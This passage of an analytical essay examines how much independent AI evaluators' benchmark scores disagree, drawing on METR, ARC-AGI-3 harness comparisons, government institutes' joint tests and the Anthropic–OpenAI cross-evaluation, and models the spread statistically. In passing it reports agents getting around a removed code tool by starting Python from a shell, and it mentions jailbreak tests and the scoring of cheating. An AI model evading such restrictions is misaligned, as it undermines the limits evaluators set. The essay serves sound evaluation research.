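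Some of the changes were matters of judgement, but one fixed what METR called a mistake. Until March 2026, its code included a term that made every curve slightly too flat. Fixing this reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### New tasks and new software

METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and at the same time replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

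METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems to find out how much the software mattered. The horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o, but changed much less for two of the other three. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either system. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation between runs caused most of the changes.

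The new results also changed the estimated rate of progress.

| Period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon, old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling times of 196 and 89 days describe different periods, so two organizations that report them do not necessarily disagree. A doubling time for the 80% horizon would be a third estimand. The figures of 109 and 89 days share a period and a success rate, so the gap between them is closer to a real disagreement. But METR estimated the two trends from slightly different sets of models, and it thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

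### One benchmark, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the goal and rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

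| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were obtained with different reasoning efforts as well as different harnesses. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 points at the low one. No single number describes the effect of the harness, because it depends on the reasoning effort evaluators choose.

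OpenAI had objected to the official harness a few weeks before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

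OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that its customers use. ARC Prize prefers a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. It says that the minimal harness measures how models compare under identical conditions, while the harness with OpenAI's preferred settings measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. More data would not make the two scores agree, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both.

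A reader who sees only one score can easily mistake a difference between harnesses for a difference between models. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score on the benchmark as 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including TNW's own, then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score with that harness was 62.7%.

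Other companies report gaps of this kind. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with a published score of 30.16%. This is weak evidence because the company is promoting its product and the two scores may not cover the same games.

A better-known harness doesn't always produce a higher score. METR (2026) tested whether its default harnesses put models at a disadvantage compared with Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Neither tool gave a longer time horizon than METR's harnesses for the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The harness mattered much more in ARC-AGI-3, partly because the standard version removed information that the model needed for its next move.

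### Three institutes test one model

Independent organizations have rarely tested one model on the same benchmark and then compared their methods. In the clearest case, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on two public benchmarks in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes this pilot in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

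The institutes all tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each put eight solved examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, but their results differed by more than five points. They shared their code and output logs and traced the gap to how much text the model could produce and how the software extracted the final answer.

| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
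|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

(The institutes reported a change only for Singapore's GSM8K score.)

The standard deviation of the three GSM8K scores fell from 3.4 to 0.9 points. The initial spread looks more like the result of a technical fault than of disagreement about how to test the model. If the software cuts off a solution or fails to find the answer in it, the model loses points for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability.

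Some real difference probably remained. The American and British scores are 1.6 points apart, which is about two standard errors if their sampling errors are independent. Both institutes used the same questions, so their scores share some of that error, which makes the gap harder to attribute to chance than this calculation suggests. The American and Singaporean institutes, whose scores ended up 0.2 points apart, had also used the same eight examples in their prompts.

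SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, including whether a model recognises questions that the text doesn't answer. The F1 score combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains. The institutes deliberately used different prompts on this benchmark to see what would happen. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions. The other two used basic instructions, with four solved examples in the Singaporean prompt and none in the British one. The institutes were measuring what the model does with different amounts of help, so debugging wouldn't have removed the gap of more than nine points.

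The three institutes were only partly independent because their experts met every week during the project. As in the finance study, the first results are therefore a better guide than the final ones to how much independent evaluators would disagree. But organizations that expect to discuss every discrepancy may take more care than organizations that publish alone.

### Joint tests with shared methods

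The network's later exercises involved more countries but gave them less freedom. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

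*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third exercise, on AI agents. One part tested whether agents would assist with fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore's institute ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and institutes from several countries then judged the records in languages their annotators could read. The main results therefore come from runs on one organization's harness that several organizations graded.

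The share of tasks that the larger model handled safely ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages. Part of this range may reflect differences between graders, because different institutes graded different languages. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes judged the same record differently, and that some marked difficult cases "not applicable" while others gave them a pass or a fail. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of all tasks, so a grader who marks a borderline pass as "not applicable" lowers it.

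Two AI judges also graded the records. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. If, for example, only the judge passes 25% of tasks and only the humans pass another 5%, they disagree on 30% of tasks and the judge's pass rate is 20 points higher. Two organizations' pass rates could differ by 20 points on identical records just because they used different graders.

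The other part of the exercise covered cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a baseline with ten attempts per task, the same tools and the same limit on output. Each organization then varied different settings.

Most of the settings mattered little. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. One model solved about 68% of Intercode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks, whereas changing the prompt moved either model's average Intercode score by no more than six points. Removing one of the agents' tools for running code had no significant overall effect. The agents often got around the restriction, for instance by starting Python from a command line, but they used far more text. A higher temperature lowered the success rate of one model but not the other.

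How evaluators count repeated attempts could matter more. On Intercode, one model had both successes and failures on 57% of the tasks, and its average success rate was also about 57%. If it solved those inconsistent tasks half the time on average, it would have solved about 85% of all tasks at least once in ten attempts. Two evaluators could then correctly publish different scores for the same attempts, about 57% for the average success rate and about 85% for the share of tasks solved at least once.

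This exercise did not test how much the three organizations disagree, because they started from a shared setup and chose a statistical model with terms for settings such as temperature and tools but none for the organization that ran the test.

### Two developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for harmful behaviour. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day. Both companies tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI. Each gave the other access through its public API and relaxed some external safety filters. Each company used its own tests, harness and graders.

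The two companies also used different model settings. Anthropic ran the Claude models in its main audit without extended thinking, a mode in which they reason at length before answering, while OpenAI kept reasoning on in most of its tests. This setting can affect the results. The Claude models did better with reasoning off in one of OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

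Both companies had built their tests around their own models. Anthropic's main harness passed tool requests as plain text, in a format the company had optimised for Claude, which made some of the tests harder for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because it used conversations that people had written to exploit those models' weaknesses. OpenAI therefore expected the Claude models to do well on it.

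The two companies agreed on some broad findings. Anthropic's main audit found o3 at least as well behaved as the Claude models overall, and OpenAI found o3 more resistant to jailbreaks than the Claude models. But the comparison could change when one company changed its method. When Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used a different auditing agent, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's errors.

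Neither company intended a precise comparison. Bowman and colleagues write that the absolute scores in their main audit are not meaningful, because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions. Without a common scale, nobody can calculate how far apart the two companies' results are.

### How many independent teams there are

| Evidence | Organizations that made the choices | What stayed the same | What differed |
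|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | One | Runs | Scoring of cheating |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | One | Runs | Curve, exclusions, task lengths |
| ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra | One | Games, scoring rule | Harness, reasoning effort |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol | Two, one for each harness | Public games, scoring rule | Harness |
| Institutes' 2024 pilot | Three | Model, benchmarks | Prompts, output limits, answer extraction |
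| 2026 exercise, fraud and leaks | One for the main runs, several for grading | Models, tasks, harness | Language, graders |
| 2026 exercise, cybersecurity | Three | Models, benchmarks, baseline | Settings, usually one at a time |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Two | Models | Tests, harness, settings, graders |

None of these cases has enough independent teams for a useful estimate of τ, the spread between organizations beyond sampling error. The 2024 pilot comes closest. Its three SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, almost none of it from sampling error, but the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 2.5 to 30 points, assuming the scores come from a normal distribution. With ten organizations, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The institutes also varied their prompts on purpose, so even a precise estimate would not measure how much evaluators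 differ when each uses the method it thinks best.

Counting organizations can also overstate how independent the evaluators are. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores to interpret its result, so the two organizations' verdicts could agree even if METR's test was inaccurate.

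## How much disagreement to expect between AI evaluators

Few organizations have independently tested the same AI model, so any forecast of their disagreement has to rely on the human studies. Holzmeister and colleagues found median heterogeneity factors (H) of 1.08 across populations, 3.36 across designs and 4.08 across analyses. To use these figures, we have to decide which parts of an AI evaluation correspond to a population, a design or an analysis.

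### Matching the sources of variation

Sampling error in an AI evaluation comes partly from the particular questions in the test and partly from the model's own randomness, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and shows that their variances add up to the total. If a model attempts each of N questions once and has an accuracy of p, the sampling error of its score is

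σ = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Suppose a model always solves 45% of the questions, never solves 25%, and solves the other 30% half the time. Its accuracy is 60%, and on 400 questions σ is 2.45 percentage points. The choice of questions contributes 2.03 points and the model's randomness 1.37 (their squares add up to σ²). Averaging many runs on the same questions would remove the 1.37 points but leave the 2.03.

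Whether the choice of questions counts as error depends on the estimand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). In the example, the standard error is 1.37 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.45 for generalized accuracy. Both standard errors are correct, but anyone who calculates τ from several organizations' reports needs to know which one each organization used.

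Rerunning a test is a poor substitute for having another organization run it, because a second organization would also change things that stay fixed between reruns. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between repeated runs explained only about 1% of the variance in results on individual questions.

| In an AI evaluation | In the human studies |
|---|---|
| Questions drawn from a larger pool, repeated runs | Sampling error |
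| The copy of the model, such as which company hosts it | Population |
| Tasks, harness, tools, reasoning effort | Design |
| Scoring rule, judge, exclusions, statistical model | Analysis |

Population differences between replication sites have the loosest parallel in AI evaluation. The evaluators all test the same model, but a hosting company may compress it or limit the length of its input, so two organizations may be testing slightly different versions without knowing it.

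The analysis of an evaluation can affect its result as much as the design. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that changing only the scoring method moved accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 61 to 67 points on average across five models. The original method was incompatible with the answer format specified in the prompt. This mismatch was an error rather than a difference of opinion, and reading a few transcripts would probably have revealed it. But readers could not have noticed it if an organization had published only the score.

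### Which human study to use

Organizations that run the same benchmark with the same harness, settings and scoring rule resemble the laboratories in Many Labs. The organizations' results may differ even less, because they all test the same model, while each laboratory had its own participants. An H of about 1.08 is a reasonable starting point for these organizations.

Evaluators can use the same benchmark and still report different scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for one model, LLaMA 65B, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The difference came from the harness. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the sampling error of each score is only about 0.4 points, too small to explain the gap. Organizations that run the same benchmark with different harnesses are more like the economists who received a detailed research design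 and then implemented it in different ways.

If several organizations score the same outputs, the closest comparison is a many-analysts study. If they write their own tasks, the closest comparisons are the projects in which teams designed competing experiments.

A question such as whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack leaves evaluators to decide nearly everything, including what counts as serious, which tasks to test, how much help to give the model and what level of success is too high. None of the projects behind the three H values gave teams this much freedom. Holzmeister and colleagues propose a study that would do so by letting every team choose both a design and an analysis, with the organisers carrying out each proposal on a separate random group of participants. No one has yet run such a study, and the figures of 3.36 and 4.08 each cover only part of the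 freedom that evaluators of dangerous capabilities have.

One analysis of AI evaluations allows a rough check. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges rate 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark, and varied the wording of the judges' instructions and other settings. Differences between the judges, including in how they rated particular answers and responded to the wording, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that account for the choice of judges, wording and other settings. That corresponds to an H of 2.1 to 3.3.

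These values fall in the range of the human studies, but they come from one researcher's list of judges and prompts, so they describe a multiverse analysis rather than a group of independent organizations. They also apply only to tests that need a judge. On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key, Messing found that the questions accounted for 80% of the variance and the prompts for less than 3%.

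### An illustration with 400 questions

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Two organizations each test a model on their own random sample of 400 questions from one large pool. The average score across all organizations of this kind would be 60%, and a model counts as dangerous if it scores above 55%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, each has a standard deviation of H × σ, and the average gap between two of them is

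average gap = (2/√π) × Hσ ≈ 1.13 × Hσ

An organization's score falls below the threshold with probability q, and the two organizations reach opposite verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q):

q = Φ(−5/(Hσ))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x, and σ is 2.45 points.

| H | Standard deviation of a score | Average gap | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sampling error only) | 2.4 points | 2.8 points | 4% |
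| 1.08 (populations) | 2.6 | 3.0 | 6% |
| 2 (cautious doubling) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 26% |
| 4.08 (analyses) | 10.0 | 11.3 | 43% |

The share of opposite verdicts can't exceed 50%, which is how often two coin tosses differ. Agreement between two organizations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because at an H of 4.08, both score the model below the threshold about 10% of the time even though the average of all evaluators is above it.

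Organizations often set their own thresholds as well. Suppose the thresholds average 55% with a standard deviation of 5 points. At an H of 2, the difference between an organization's score and its threshold then has a standard deviation of 7 points, and the rate of opposite verdicts rises from 26% to 36%.

### Why H cannot simply be carried over

H depends on sample size, which here is the number of questions. In the example, an H of 2 implies that

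τ = σ√(H² − 1) = 4.24 points

With 1,600 questions, σ halves to 1.22 points. If the organizations' methods stay the same, so does τ, and the average gap drops only from 5.5 to 5.0 points. H rises from 2 to 3.6, so applying the old value to the larger test would underestimate the average gap as 2.8 points.

The organizations' confidence intervals also become more misleading as the number of questions grows. With 400 questions, 67% of the usual 95% intervals would contain the average across evaluators, but with 1,600 questions only 41% would. Messing also found that the usual intervals missed more often as the number of comparisons grew in data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models.

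Sharing data reduces a gap only to the extent that sampling error caused it. If both organizations score the same outputs, their sampling error cancels, and the average gap is 1.13 × τ, or 4.8 points. If they use the same 400 questions but run the model separately, only the error from the choice of questions cancels, which leaves an average gap of 5.0 points for the model in the example. The benefit is much greater when methods barely differ. At an H of 1.08, τ is 1.0 point, and scoring the same outputs would reduce the average gap from 3.0 points to 1.1.

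Test scores also differ from the effect sizes measured in the human studies because they cannot go above 100%, so a τ of 4.24 points makes no sense for a model that scores 98%. The differences between organizations more plausibly stay constant in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A τ of 4.24 points at a score of 60% would then shrink to about 0.35 points at 98%. Sampling error shrinks less, to 0.70 points, so H falls from 2 to about 1.1 even though the organizations have changed nothing.

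The effects of technical faults don't shrink in this way. A scoring program that marks one in ten correct answers as wrong turns a score of 98% into 88%. When a model is close to the maximum score, a large gap between two organizations' results is therefore more likely to come from a fault than from a difference in judgement.

At the other end of the scale, the normal approximation breaks down. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the formula for σ gives zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 about one time in twenty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that intervals based on this approximation fail on small benchmarks. The illustration is therefore least reliable for tests of dangerous capabilities, which often have few tasks and few successes.

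### How little three evaluators reveal

Measuring τ directly would avoid these problems, but it takes many organizations. If the scores of k organizations have an observed standard deviation of s, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from s√((k − 1)/b) to s√((k − 1)/a), where a and b are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

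| Organizations | Interval, as a multiple of the observed value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

Suppose three organizations' scores have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the value that an H of 2 produces in the illustration. After subtracting sampling error, τ could be anything from 0.7 to 31 points. The organizations could therefore agree almost perfectly or disagree too much for their scores to be useful. With ten organizations, the range would be 2.3 to 8.6 points.

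If no more organizations can be added, adding benchmarks can still narrow the interval. With three organizations each running ten benchmarks, the interval would run from 0.77 to 1.4 times the observed value, if τ is the same for every benchmark and each organization's deviation on one benchmark is unrelated to its deviations on the others. The second condition is doubtful, because an organization with a weak harness would tend to score low on all ten.

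Expert guesses are unlikely to fill the gap, since the finance researchers greatly underestimated how widely their own results would vary.

### How AI evaluators differ from research teams

A many-analysts study can recruit more than a hundred teams, but the pool of AI evaluators is small and its members depend on one another. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the three joint exercises of the ten-member international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran their own tests in at least one exercise, but there is no record that Canada or Kenya ever ran a model. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, which a lead institute ran and scored with its own instruments. A report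 can therefore name many more institutes than made independent choices.

Evaluators are also not a random sample. Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing that access. An evaluator with an unusual method or a record of alarming findings may never get to test the model, which would make the published results more alike than the results of all competent evaluators. The random-effects model does not require random selection, but it does require exchangeability, which means having no prior reason to expect one evaluator to report higher scores than another, and with AI evaluators there is often such a reason.

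One such reason is the effort that goes into *capability elicitation*, which includes writing better prompts, providing better tools and allowing more attempts. Evaluators who do more of this usually get higher scores. The same group of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. It also warns of the opposite mistake, in which evaluators overfit their prompts by tuning them on the questions they later report.

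To prevent overfitting, the guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and reporting results only on the rest. With a 400-question benchmark, this leaves 80 to 120 questions for the final score and raises σ from 2.45 points to between 4.5 and 5.5. An evaluator who follows this advice on a small benchmark may therefore publish a noisier score than one who tunes and reports on all the questions.

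In a human study, the average is usually the best estimate of the effect. But if the question is whether a model can do something dangerous and evaluators differ in effort, the average would be too low, because one genuine success is stronger evidence than several failures by evaluators who tried less hard. The highest score, however, tends to be too high even if everyone made the same effort. In the illustration with an H of 2, the highest of three scores is on average 4.1 points above the mean.

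The network's guidance recommends established software such as Inspect and Moonshot, which reduces the risk that each organization introduces its own errors. But a fault in the shared software would not show up in τ.

Under the guidance, evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's reported scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to check whether a hosting company is serving a faulty copy of the model. However, evaluators who look for mistakes only when their scores differ from the developer's will miss mistakes that make the scores agree.

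Evaluators may also have an interest in the result. A developer benefits from high scores on useful skills and low scores on dangerous ones, and a firm that sells evaluations benefits from keeping its clients. The judges that evaluators use can add a similar bias. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that a judge from the same provider as GPT-5.5 rated that model about 10 percentage points more leniently, after adjustment for the judge's general leniency. The 95% interval includes zero, so the evidence is weak. But if the bias is real, two organizations that use judges from different companies could rank the same models differently.

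### When to expect more or less disagreement

Disagreement should be smallest when every question is graded against an answer key, the organizations run the same version of the same code, and the model scores close to 0% or 100%. A new NIST programme standardizes testing further by having the agency test models itself. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme uses common metrics and scoring, and datasets that developers cannot see. This should make scores for different models easier to compare and reduce the risk that a model has trained on the questions. But because NIST is the only evaluator, the programme won't show how much its scores depend on NIST's choices.

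Disagreement should be largest when organizations write their own tasks, a person or an AI model has to judge the answers, and the tested model succeeds on roughly half of the tasks. Long tasks with tools probably add to it, because the harness has more chances to help or hinder the model. A difference in purpose can matter more than any of these. The network's guidance is to hold prompts constant for some purposes and tailor them to each model for others, so two organizations could both follow it and still measure different things.

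How often verdicts differ also depends on how far a model's average score is from the threshold. In the illustration with an H of 2, two organizations would reach opposite verdicts about 0.2% of the time on a model whose average score is 15 points above the threshold, compared with 26% for a model 5 points above it. Organizations with very different methods may therefore agree about nearly every model until one scores close to the threshold.

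### What evaluators would have to publish

To estimate τ, we need scores from several organizations for the same model and estimand, each with a standard error. Every organization also has to state whether its standard error covers the choice of questions or only repeated runs.

Results for individual questions are nearly as important, because they show how much sampling error the organizations share. Full outputs are even more useful, because the organizations can score each other's. If three organizations each run the model and score all three sets of outputs, they produce nine scores. Differences between the sets of outputs come from design and sampling error, and differences between scorers of the same outputs come from analysis.

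Batzner and colleagues have built a common format that holds most of this information. It records who ran the evaluation, whether they developed the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used, how uncertain the result is and, optionally, the results for individual questions. By May 2026, the accompanying public database held more than 200,000 results. It keeps conflicting scores as separate records, so researchers could eventually use it to estimate τ for popular benchmarks. But many of its entries come from leaderboards and papers that left out the settings, and the format accepts incomplete records.

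It would also help if evaluators kept a record of the settings they tried and discarded, as the network's guidance recommends, because this shows how much effort went into elicitation. Evaluators should also publish the score they had before comparing results with anyone else, because the gap between government institutes' scores on a mathematics test shrank sharply after the institutes debugged their code together.

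Some of this information is too sensitive to publish. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, summarizes the Canadian institute's case for "maximum transparency" with exceptions for details such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards and methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. These exceptions cover many of the evaluations where disagreement is likely to be largest. Organizations could still publish a pass or fail for each task under a code number without revealing the task. If they used the same tasks and code numbers, these results would be enough to calculate the sampling error they share.
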